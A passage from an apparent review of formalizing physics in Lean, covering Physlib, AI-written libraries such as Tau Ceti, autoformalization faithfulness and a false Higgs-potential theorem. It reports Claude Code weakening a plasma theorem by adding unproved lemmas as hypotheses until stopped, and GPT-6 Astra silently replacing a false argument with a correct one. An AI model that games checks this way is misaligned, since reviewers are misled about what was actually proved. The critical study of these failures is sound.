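Operators on infinite-dimensional spaces are better covered, but only in part. Quantum mechanics needs them because position x and momentum p satisfy

xp − px = iħ,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. No finite matrices can satisfy this equation. For n × n matrices the diagonal entries of xp − px always add up to zero, but those on the right add up to iħn. Mathlib has the functional analysis behind inverse problems, in which one infers causes from measurements, according to *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026). It also has a theorem about a test of quantum entanglement in the language of C*-algebras, which covers infinite-dimensional systems.

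Most quantum libraries in Lean are limited to finite dimensions. *AxQM* (2026) explains that in finite dimensions Mathlib provides the spectral theorem, traces and tensor products without extra conditions. *Lean-Quantum* (2026) and *Lean-QIT* (2026) are also finite-dimensional, and *Lean-QIT* had grown to over 150,000 lines by July 2026. These libraries can describe any finite number of qubits, but not the position of an electron in an atom.

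Mathlib has the foundations for stochastic processes, which are quantities that change randomly over time. It includes martingales, which model fair games, and AI tools have used its probability theory to prove the central limit theorem. At the end of 2025, Brownian motion, the standard model of diffusion, was available in Lean only through a separate project.

General relativity is formulated in differential geometry. Mathlib defines smooth manifolds, the curved spaces that the theory uses, but much of differential geometry still seems to be missing. Tau Ceti's README lists differential geometry and Sobolev spaces, a basic tool for partial differential equations, as examples of standard material that its AI contributors intend to formalize without waiting for others.

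### Physlib

Tooby-Smith started a Lean library for particle physics in 2024, described in *HepLean* (2024), and later renamed it PhysLean as it took in other fields. Lean-QuantumInfo began separately as a loose collection of facts about quantum information. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, explain that it became a coherent library when they concentrated on proving one recent theorem. The two have since merged to form Physlib, but its README describes them as "essentially disjoint halves" that still share little code. (*Lean4Physics* (2025) introduces a different library, also called PhysLib, as the basis for a benchmark.)

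The PhysLean half has selected results in classical mechanics, electromagnetism, relativity, condensed matter, quantum field theory and string theory, but no field is close to complete. It also has tools that physicists use across fields, such as index notation for tensors and Wick's theorem, which simplifies products of quantum fields. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts 207,000 lines in Physlib and 2.36 million in Mathlib.

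Contributors to Physlib start from whatever model or equation suits their calculation and prove what follows from it, rather than deriving everything from one set of axioms for all of physics. For the falling ball, someone could start from y″ = −g and derive the landing time without mentioning Newton's law of gravitation. Someone else could later connect the two by proving that Newton's law gives y″ = −g approximately near the Earth's surface. This lets physicists formalize useful results without waiting for agreement on foundations. Other projects, including a construction of a free quantum field, do start from axioms.

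Contributions to the core library need careful review and an explanation of the physics behind each definition. Large or AI-written contributions can go into PhyslibAlpha, a separate layer in the same repository, after automatic checks and a "one-look" review. The reviewer checks that the material is mainstream physics, looks reasonable and is in the right place. The maintainers do not promise to repair a contribution if a later change breaks it.

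Few other projects build on Physlib so far. The *Physlib* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists two packages that depend on it. One is Epsilon Eridani, which AI systems write and review.

Physicists and engineers had formalized smaller pieces of science before Physlib. One group used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify models of optical systems, and another formalized parts of special relativity in Rocq in 2017. Rocq also has a verified implementation of Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. Most of the physics formalized in Isabelle has been on a smaller scale.

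Coverage outside physics is sparse. Chemists followed their work on adsorption in Lean with verified calculations of surface area. In biology, Krippendorf and colleagues mention a formalization of the continuous π-calculus, a language for describing biochemical interactions. These examples fall far short of a library where a chemist or biologist could expect to find the definitions for a new paper.

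### A theorem about plasma

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what it takes to work beyond the libraries. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations describe how the charged particles of a plasma move, collide and produce electric and magnetic fields. Ilin wanted to know what a plasma must look like if it no longer changes. The plasma is in a box whose opposite faces are joined, so a particle that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one.

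In such a box, the theorem gives the same density everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. The velocities v follow the Maxwell distribution,

f(v) = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v|²/2T),

where ρ is the density and T the temperature in suitable units.

The proof starts from the fact that collisions cannot reduce entropy. In a steady state they cannot raise it either, so the velocities at each point must follow a Maxwell distribution. The density, temperature and average drift could still vary from place to place. Substituting this distribution into the steady-state equation gives a polynomial in v that must be zero for every v, so the terms of each degree must vanish separately. The cubic terms vanish only if the temperature is uniform, and the quadratic terms only if the drift is uniform. A nonzero uniform drift would carry a net electric current, which Ampère's law rules out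 in this box, so the drift is zero. Gauss's law then implies that the density is uniform and the electric field is zero.

Each of these techniques was known, but Ilin found no earlier statement of the full result. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in a five-turn conversation, and Ilin checked it by hand and found no mathematical errors. Anthropic's Claude Code then translated it into Lean over ten days in March 2026, with help from Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle, which proved 111 of the 220 statements it received and disproved 28. Ilin wrote no code but sent Claude 229 prompts and spent about 50 hours supervising. The subscription cost $200, but the same use would have cost about $6,300 at Anthropic's developer prices.

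Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the theorem, so Claude had to build the collision term, calculus on the box and much else. About half of the final 10,445 lines are this groundwork. Some 4,000 lines of estimates deal solely with the part of the collision term that grows without limit as two particles' velocities approach each other.

Much of the supervision went into keeping Claude from weakening the theorem. When Claude could not prove a lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem as a hypothesis. Lean accepts this, but the theorem then applies to fewer cases, and in the extreme case one could "prove" anything by assuming it. After four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Ilin told Claude to mark such gaps with `sorry` instead, and the finished theorem has 12 hypotheses.

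One mistake went unnoticed for all ten days. The theorem required the plasma's distribution to be analytic (described by a power series near every point), but Ilin had intended only that it be smooth. Claude and Ilin read the symbol ⊤ in the Lean code as "smooth", but in Mathlib it means "analytic". Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, noticed the mistake immediately, having checked only that line. Ilin replaced the condition with a weaker one and the proof still worked, so the corrected theorem covers more cases than the original.

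Thousands of lines of accepted proof had not exposed the mistake, because an assumption that is too strong makes a theorem easier to prove. Ilin admits that other definitions, such as the collision term, could contain similar errors. Reviewers also suggested proving that the Maxwell distribution satisfies all 12 hypotheses. Ilin added this proof, which shows that the theorem is not true merely because nothing meets its conditions.

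### Charges in grand unified theories

In *Physics as Code*, Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith (2026) put more of their effort into reusable definitions. They worked on grand unified theories, which treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of one force. In models based on the symmetry group SU(5), string theory can add further symmetries that give particles extra charges. An interaction is possible only if the extra charges of the particles involved add up to zero. The physicists wanted to find every set of charges that allows the interaction giving the top quark its mass but forbids dangerous interactions, such as those that could make protons decay.

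In the example, each charge is a whole number from −3 to 3. There are two kinds of Higgs particle, and each is either absent or has one of the seven charges, which gives 8 × 8 possibilities. Each of two kinds of matter can have any selection of the seven charges, which gives 2⁷ × 2⁷ possibilities. Multiplied together, these make 1,048,576 combinations, and 102 of them meet all the conditions.

An ordinary program could test a million combinations quickly, but a reader would have to trust that it covered every case. Krippendorf and Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a combination is on their list exactly when it meets the conditions. Their proof relies on the fact that adding charges can allow new interactions but never forbids existing ones. Every suitable combination therefore contains a smallest set of charges that allows the top-quark interaction. The procedure starts from these smallest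 sets, adds a Higgs charge and a matter charge to complete them, and then adds one charge at a time, discarding any combination that allows a dangerous interaction. It misses no suitable combination, because adding charges to a discarded one would never remove the dangerous interaction.

The two physicists chose definitions that match how people in the field already build models. They also had to settle conventions, such as storing one of the Higgs charges with the opposite sign. Because the definitions are in Physlib, people working on later projects can use the same convention instead of choosing their own and risking a sign error.

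The 102 combinations are candidates rather than working models. The classification ignores how many particles have each charge, and it does not check for unwanted extra particles or for anomalies, which would make the quantum theory inconsistent. Physicists can apply these tests later to 102 cases instead of a million.

### Libraries written by AI

Tau Ceti is an experiment in filling the gaps much faster, backed by the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which pays people to review Mathlib contributions. Humans write roadmaps and review criteria, while AI systems write the code and review each other's work. Asher and Pellegrino measured 6.5 million lines in Tau Ceti, nearly three times as many as in Mathlib. The Lean FRO's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 lists partial differential equations among Tau Ceti's current themes, so some of the gaps that affect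 physics may close soon.

The main objection is that possibly no person has read the definitions. Tau Ceti's README describes definitions formalized by AI as "a priori, untrustworthy". Its AI reviewers have instructions to look for wrong definitions and empty statements, and its organizers hope to build further trust by proving many theorems that use each definition. Krippendorf and colleagues call this trust by reuse, as opposed to trust by authority, in which a reviewer vouches for the content. They doubt that results deserve trust if no human has checked the definitions.

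Reuse provides evidence of correctness, as the classification of finite simple groups shows, but that evidence is strongest when a later theorem would fail if the definition were wrong. The plasma theorem did not fail when its smoothness condition was wrong, and someone who knew Mathlib's conventions found the problem by reading one line.

A second dispute is whether other projects can use this code at all. Asher and Pellegrino compared the libraries using simple statistics. One is the average number of facts established inside a proof, where no other proof can use them. Another is the share of definitions and theorems marked private, which other files cannot use. The table includes CSLib, a computer science library, and CSLib Frontier, an AI-written library on the same subject. The count of definitions and theorems excludes those Lean generates automatically, so Mathlib's total is lower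 than the one on its own statistics page.

| Library | Code written by | Lines | Definitions and theorems | Internal facts per theorem | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 2,358,000 | 254,173 | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| Physlib | people | 207,000 | 13,915 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| CSLib | people | 49,000 | 4,776 | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6,500,000 | 366,101 | 0.89 | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1,836,000 | 109,786 | 1.61 | 18.7% |

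"People" here means that people review every contribution, even if AI helped to draft it. One-off proofs by Mathlib's own community are similar to the longer, more self-contained proofs, with 0.89 internal facts per theorem, so those traits are not necessarily a fault of AI. But only 3.3 per cent of the material in the community's one-off proofs is marked private, so the difference in private material is harder to explain this way. None of these statistics measures whether a definition is correct.

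AI also adds to the work of the people who review library contributions. Mathlib has long had a backlog, and an AI system can produce a new contribution much faster than a volunteer can read it. Krippendorf and colleagues describe common problems: results in the wrong place, lemmas that the library already has, and theorems with impressive physical names that merely unpack a definition. They add that reviewers get little credit, although reviewing is now scarcer than contributing. Mathlib can pay some of its reviewers, but Physlib has no such arrangement, and its README lists seven maintainers.

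One response is to send AI-written code to a library other than Mathlib. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, discusses an earlier proposal for a "merely true" library, which would accept anything Lean had checked, regardless of duplication or style. Tau Ceti has stricter standards but also spares Mathlib's reviewers extra work, since its organizers will not submit its code to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may adapt whatever they find useful.

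In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, some of Lean's leading mathematicians support large-scale formalization but oppose recent calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They warn that a badly organized effort would at best waste resources and more likely "do lasting damage". The warning has some merit, because poor definitions are hard to replace once many other results depend on them. But waiting leads to duplicated work, because every project that needs a missing definition must write its own, as Ilin did.

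*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* proposes a compromise for its field, in which people check that the formal statements match the intended ones but don't read the proofs. Such a review could focus on the definitions behind a particular result. Palomar, the Lean FRO's registry of checked results, could help because it publishes each result's exact statement, the libraries the result depends on, and reviewers' comments.

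## Can AI translate a derivation into formal language faithfully?

Even with a complete library of formal definitions, an AI translator would still have to work out which ones a derivation uses. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six formal objects that an ordinary integral sign with limits a and b could stand for, including the Riemann integral, the more general Lebesgue integral, and the claim that one function is an antiderivative of another. A physicist picks the right reading from context without noticing the choice, but an AI translator has to choose explicitly for every symbol in the derivation.

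### The translation loop

An autoformalization system first picks out the claims in a text and works out how they depend on each other. It then chooses a formal definition for each object, writes each claim as a formal statement and looks for a proof. If Lean rejects the code, the system revises it using the error message and tries again.

*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this loop. The system drafts every statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. A language model then compares each draft with the source and either approves it or returns it for another draft. The system locks the approved statements before it starts to prove them, so it cannot make a proof easier by changing the claim.

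The loop works much better for proofs than for statements. When a proof is faulty, an error message shows where it failed, and a system can go through thousands of attempts without human help. But a wrong statement often produces no error message. Lean rejects malformed statements, such as one that adds a number to a vector, but it can't detect a change in meaning because it doesn't compare the statement with the original text. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore judge AI to be weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs.

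### FormalScience

In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) tried the loop on 200 university physics derivations, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. GPT-5.1 turned each derivation into a question with a worked answer. GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a Lean version and revised it until it compiled. After that, a physicist asked the model how well its code matched the worked answer, judged the reply and, if necessary, told the model to improve the code, for up to three rounds. The work took one physicist about a month and cost about $50. The resulting dataset, FormalPhysics, contains a question, a written solution and a complete Lean proof for each problem.

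All 200 proofs compile, but many no longer mean the same thing as the originals. Meadows and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check whether each formal statement kept the logic of the original and represented the mathematical objects correctly. FormalPhysics scored lower on both criteria than the six mathematics datasets they compared it with. The table compares FormalPhysics with systems that translated the same problems without human help. All figures are percentages.

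| System | Compiles | Keeps the logic | Keeps the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.1, with a revision | 17.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Kimina-7B, one attempt | 51.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as an agent | 31.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| FormalScience, with a physicist | 100.0 | 72.0 | 72.5 |

Translations by Kimina, a small model trained for autoformalization, compiled more than three times as often as GPT-5.1's but rarely kept the original meaning, so a high compile rate is not evidence of faithfulness. The scores for meaning are rough, because a second, smaller judge gave GPT-5.1's first attempts 28 per cent for logic and the first judge gave them 76.5 per cent. Both judges still ranked GPT-5.1 first among the models they both assessed. All the translation models date from 2025, and current ones write Lean far more reliably.

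Meadows and colleagues sort the changes in meaning into four kinds, which can occur together:

- Notational collapse replaces a physical object with a simpler one. For example, a quantum state, which is a vector, becomes a single complex number. This happened in more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs.
- Abstraction elevation replaces a calculation with a general or trivial fact, in about a quarter of the dataset. One problem derives the potential energy of a charge q by integrating the electric force from infinity. The Lean theorem is q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r), where φ is the potential.
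- Proof strategy substitution reaches the right conclusion by a different route, in about a third of cases.
- Implicit premise selection adds conditions that the text left out, such as a denominator not being zero. This occurred in about a quarter of cases and is usually an improvement, but only about 2 per cent showed this change alone.

A formal translation can lose most of the physics, as happens in one derivation of Gauss's law for gravity. The written argument integrates an equation for the gravitational potential over a volume, then uses the divergence theorem to turn one side into a flux through the surface. The Lean version takes three real numbers, S, V₁ and V₂, assumes that V₁ = 4πG·V₂ and S = V₁, and concludes that S = 4πG·V₂. This is valid, but nothing in the theorem connects the three numbers to a field, a volume or a surface.

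### The number operator

Another problem in FormalPhysics concerns the number operator N, which counts the quanta of energy in an oscillator such as a vibrating molecule. In suitable units, the oscillator's position q and momentum p satisfy the commutation relation qp − pq = i. The number operator is N = a†a, where

a = (q + ip)/√2 and a† = (q − ip)/√2.

Multiplying these out while keeping q and p in order gives

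N = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)) = ½(q² + p²) − ½.

The oscillator's energy is ½(q² + p²), so it equals N + ½. The lowest value of N is 0, so the oscillator has an energy of ½ even in its lowest state. This zero-point energy is a purely quantum effect.

The Lean version declares q and p to be complex numbers and proves that

a†a = ½(p² − i(pq) + i(qp) + q²).

Someone comparing this with the textbook formula would find every term in place. But complex numbers can be multiplied in either order, so pq = qp and the two middle terms cancel. This leaves ½(q² + p²) without the −½, so the zero-point energy is lost. Lean accepts the proof because the theorem is true for complex numbers.

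Adding the commutation relation qp − pq = i as a hypothesis would make matters worse, because qp − pq is always 0 for complex numbers. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean could then prove any formula for N, right or wrong. Finite matrices cannot satisfy the relation either.

A faithful version would take q and p from an algebra in which the order of multiplication matters, and assume the relation there. It should also include an example to show that the assumption is possible. One can let q multiply a function f(x) by x, and let p differentiate it and multiply the result by −i. Then

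(qp − pq)f = −ixf′ + i(xf)′ = if,

as required.

Meadows and colleagues attribute much of the drift to Lean's lack of direct support for vector calculus and for Dirac notation, the usual notation of quantum mechanics. That explanation is plausible for Gauss's law but not here, because Mathlib has algebras in which the order of multiplication matters, and another proof in FormalPhysics uses one to describe how a position operator changes with time.

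### Translations that repair the argument

A translation can also change a proof while leaving the theorem intact. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, the AI receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate every definition, lemma and argument without changing the meaning, and only this kind of translation checks the written argument.

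They demonstrate the difference with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorizes p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. Both claims fail at x = 0, where the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. They told the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took the accepted code as confirmation of the written proof would believe a false formula.

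This happens because the loop ends when Lean accepts a proof of the main statement, whether or not that proof follows the text. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can finish only by departing from it.

Locking the intermediate statements, as Milikić and colleagues do, should prevent some of these repairs. The false claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² would become a separate statement, which no prover could prove. But this works only if the translator writes down the false formula without correcting it and the reviewing model approves the translation.

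### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The main example in the critique by Bastounis and colleagues is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of viscous fluids. OpenAI published a long paper together with a Lean version, which took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours to write and check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two main theorems. In both, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth forces for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One covers unbounded space, where it rules out smooth solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded, and the other covers a periodic box. They correspond to two of the outcomes in the official Millennium Prize problem statement.

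The paper and the code sometimes differ inside the proof. Lemma 8.6 takes a smooth function F with average zero on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined, and solves for the function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

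To see where these numbers come from, break F into waves labelled by k, with larger |k| for finer ripples. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave amplitudes shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), up to a constant. Solving for φ can enlarge each amplitude by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to (1 + |k|)^m. Together this gives

(1 + |k|)^m · (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

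In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all waves is finite because the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and ends with a fourth power, so its sum is also finite.

Both estimates therefore appear to be right, and requiring the extra derivative doesn't affect this proof, because F has infinitely many. But Lean has checked only the weaker estimate, so anyone who applies the paper's version to a function with only m + 4 derivatives is relying on the written argument alone.

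In another example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them. As a result, the Lean bound includes an additional quantity, which makes the two versions hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate both discrepancies with replies from GPT-6 Astra, which took just over three minutes to describe each one. The prompts identified the suspect passage, so the replies do not show how well the model would find such discrepancies unaided. Checking them by hand was slow. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

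### Does the written argument matter?

One reply to this critique is that flaws in the accompanying paper cannot make the theorem false if the main formal statement is faithful and Lean has checked a proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues grant this. The reply is strong in the Navier–Stokes case, where experts can compare a short formal statement with an official one. If the two match, the difference in Lemma 8.6 does not affect the theorem, because the kernel has confirmed that the weaker estimate is enough.

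The reply is weaker for an ordinary scientific derivation. Physicists reuse intermediate formulas, such as the jet function in Schwartz's calculation, so an error in one of them matters even if the final result is right. There is also seldom an official statement to compare with, so the AI usually has to translate the main claim as well, and it can mistranslate that claim, as in the number operator and Gauss's law examples.

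Sometimes the code leaves out the main claim altogether, as it does for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers from October that came with Lean code. In the Xena post, Buzzard gives the example of Paper 194, which announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the translations were complete.

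### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem from which they conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". It starts from an innocent-looking textbook passage. The author chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

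The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if there is such an n. When k is at least nine, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether such an n exists, even with the help of a device that could solve the halting problem (whether a given computer program ever stops). More elaborate definitions of n lead to questions that even stronger devices could not answer, without limit.

A Lean translation can hide a gap in a textbook definition. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that was left undefined in the textbook.

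The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that translation is this hard. A translator can leave open whether n exists by making existence a hypothesis or stating it as a separate, unproved claim. The difficulty arises because Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator always to produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible, a standard human mathematicians could not meet either. The default value of 0 is a more practical concern, because similar defaults occur throughout Lean.

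### Automatic tests of statements

Lean assigns a value to many expressions that have none in ordinary mathematics. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A formal theorem could therefore be true even though it states that the gravitational force GMm/r² is finite at every distance r, including r = 0.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs that look for such hazards, as well as for counterexamples and hypotheses that contradict each other. They ran the programs on 10,318 statements from five collections of test problems for AI provers (counting different versions of a collection separately) and found 398 proven faults, along with 4,833 warnings. Half of the proven faults came from one collection that had entered problems as axioms, so a prover could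 "solve" them by citing the axiom.

A warning is only a reason to recheck the statement, since the source may rule out the dangerous value in a way the program cannot recognize. The programs also never compare a statement with its source, so they would not flag the complex numbers in the number operator example.

Proving expected properties, as in the kinetic energy example, does test whether a translation has the intended meaning. For the number operator, a physicist could ask for a proof that aa† − a†a = 1, which follows from the commutation relation. If a and a† were translated as complex numbers, the left side would be 0, so the proof would fail and expose the mistake. No one seems to have measured how many translation errors such lemmas catch in practice.

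Another test is to try to prove the statement itself, but a prover's failure is only weak evidence that the statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, and after the corrections one solved only three and the other only two.

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal that a formal statement doesn't match the intended one. The AI prover Aristotle solved number 124 in a list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared. Conversely, a proof of a hard theorem, such as the classification of finite simple groups, is evidence that the formal statement is faithful.

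### Comparing two versions

In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language so that someone can compare it with the source. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation also needs checking. In Ilin's plasma theorem, for example, Claude would probably have translated the misread condition back as "smooth", and the two texts would have matched despite the misreading. Back-translation should work better with a different model that has not seen the source. A literal translation of the number operator theorem would begin with "for all complex numbers q and p", which should alarm a physicist.

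Proofs of equivalence are more rigorous. A program tries to derive each of two formal statements from the other. If it succeeds, they are equivalent, but if it fails, they may still be equivalent. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used this method to test whether rewording a theorem changes its translation. They applied 60 rewording rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", to undergraduate and competition problems.

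Among four OpenAI models, between 11 and 24 per cent of the translations compiled. When the translations of both the original and the reworded version compiled, they were usually identical or nearly so. Rewording therefore stopped the code from compiling more often than it changed the meaning. In one case, the program failed to identify two correct ways of stating that an equation has infinitely many solutions as equivalent. One used an infinite set, and the other used a function that assigns a different solution to each natural number.

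Wording also affects translations of theorems with their proofs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got between 17.2 and 22.5 per cent of competition problems fully correct, depending on the style of the text.

Equivalence with a reference statement is useful only if the reference is right, as one of Feng, Lou and Sharma's examples unintentionally shows. The exercise is to prove that the remainders modulo n do not form a group under multiplication when n is greater than 1. When the exercise was worded "Prove that", OpenAI's o3 wrote that no group structure exists on the set of remainders, and the program confirmed that this was equivalent to the reference. When it was worded "We show that", o3 wrote that some remainder has no multiplicative inverse. The paper counts the second version as a failure because it is weaker.

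The second version is in fact correct. Under the first, no operation makes the remainders a group, which is false because they form a group under addition. The reference is equivalent to the first version, so it must be false too. The second version is true because 0 has no multiplicative inverse, and it expresses what the exercise asks.

### Readers

Language models can compare a formal statement with its source and look for differences. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose errors were already known. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its flags were correct, which is about three false alarms for each error it found. It was better at noticing wrong definitions and missing conditions than subtler changes in the translation. Newer models probably do better, but they can still misread the source in the same way as the translator.

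A project at Meta shows the risk of relying on AI to check faithfulness. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements had been formalized. He could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error.

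Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider human review the gold standard, but the reviewer has to understand both the subject and the formal language. FormalScience was designed for physicists without deep experience of Lean, and a physicist missed the error in its number operator theorem despite surely knowing that position and momentum do not commute.

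## What errors has formalization found in published work?

When someone cannot prove the formal version of a published claim, either the translation or the paper may be wrong. In a few known cases, the error was in the paper. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes the clearest example in physics, a false theorem that had stood for twenty years.

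### A false theorem about two Higgs fields

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, whose value at each point in space is a pair of complex numbers called a doublet. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second doublet. Its potential V gives the energy for any values Φ₁ and Φ₂ of the two fields. V must be bounded below, meaning there is a number c such that V ≥ c for all field values. Otherwise the fields could keep releasing energy forever and the model would have no stable vacuum. V depends on six real and four complex parameters, so physicists want a simple test of which parameter values keep it bounded below.

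Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published such a test in 2006, in a paper that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith set out to add its results to Physlib as a routine exercise. He chose the paper because, given its mathematical style, he expected it to be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error. He also knew of no doubts about it in the literature.

The test starts with a change of variables. Let K₀ = |Φ₁|² + |Φ₂|² be the overall size of the fields, and let k be a vector with components

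k₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)/K₀, k₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)/K₀, k₃ = (|Φ₁|² − |Φ₂|²)/K₀,

where Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the doublets. The length of k is never more than 1, and every such k occurs for some choice of fields. The potential then becomes

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the terms of V that are quadratic in the fields and J₄ from the quartic terms. Tooby-Smith proved all of this in Lean.

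The 2006 paper then claims that V is bounded below exactly when every k of length at most 1 satisfies the following condition:

J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

The condition looks right when k is fixed because it guarantees a lowest value of V in each direction, but it does not prevent these lowest values from falling without limit as k varies. For a fixed k, if J₄ is positive, the squared term eventually dominates and V rises as K₀ grows. If J₄ is zero, V is a straight line in K₀, which never falls below zero as long as its slope J₂ is not negative.

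Tooby-Smith's counterexample is the potential

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴,

for which J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the condition: J₄ is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, and so J₂ is zero too.

The Lean proof that this potential is unbounded uses a fairly complicated choice of fields, but a simple one also works. Take Φ₁ = (a, 0) and Φ₂ = (a − i, 0) for a positive number a. The doublets differ by i, so the quartic term is 1. Their inner product is a² − ai, so the quadratic term is −2a. Together,

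V = 1 − 2a,

which is −19 for a = 10 and −1,999 for a = 1,000. As a grows, k changes too, and moves towards the point (1, 0, 0), where J₄ vanishes. If one stopped at any of these directions and only increased K₀, the potential would bottom out at −a² and then rise.

The corrected condition requires one floor for all directions. When J₄ is positive and J₂ negative, completing the square shows that the lowest value of V in direction k is −J₂²/(4J₄). V is therefore bounded below exactly when there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1,

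J₄(k) ≥ 0, and J₂(k)² ≤ 4cJ₄(k) wherever J₂(k) < 0.

In the counterexample, J₂²/(4J₄) equals a² for the fields above, so no c is large enough. Tooby-Smith also proved this version in Lean. It is harder to use than the false one because one has to find c or show that none exists. He considers it an open question whether a simpler condition would work.

The mistake is an exchange of quantifiers, from "for every direction there is a floor" to "there is one floor that works for every direction". Writing the proof in Lean exposes it because the author has to supply the floor c before considering an arbitrary direction k, so c cannot depend on k. Other machine checks would probably have missed it. Computer algebra would have confirmed the reduction to J₂ and J₄, which is correct, and a numerical search over random parameters would almost never hit a case where J₄ just touches zero.

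Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper is false, but its condition fails only in such borderline cases, where J₂ and J₄ are both zero for the same k. If J₄ is positive for every k, it has a positive minimum, so a single lower bound on V holds in all directions. The same is true if J₂ is positive wherever J₄ is zero, because V then cannot fall below zero near those points. Many physicists also test stability using only the quartic terms, so the error does not affect their conclusions. Tooby-Smith therefore expects little effect on later results, and no major effect on the 2006 paper's other topics, such as the masses of the Higgs particles.

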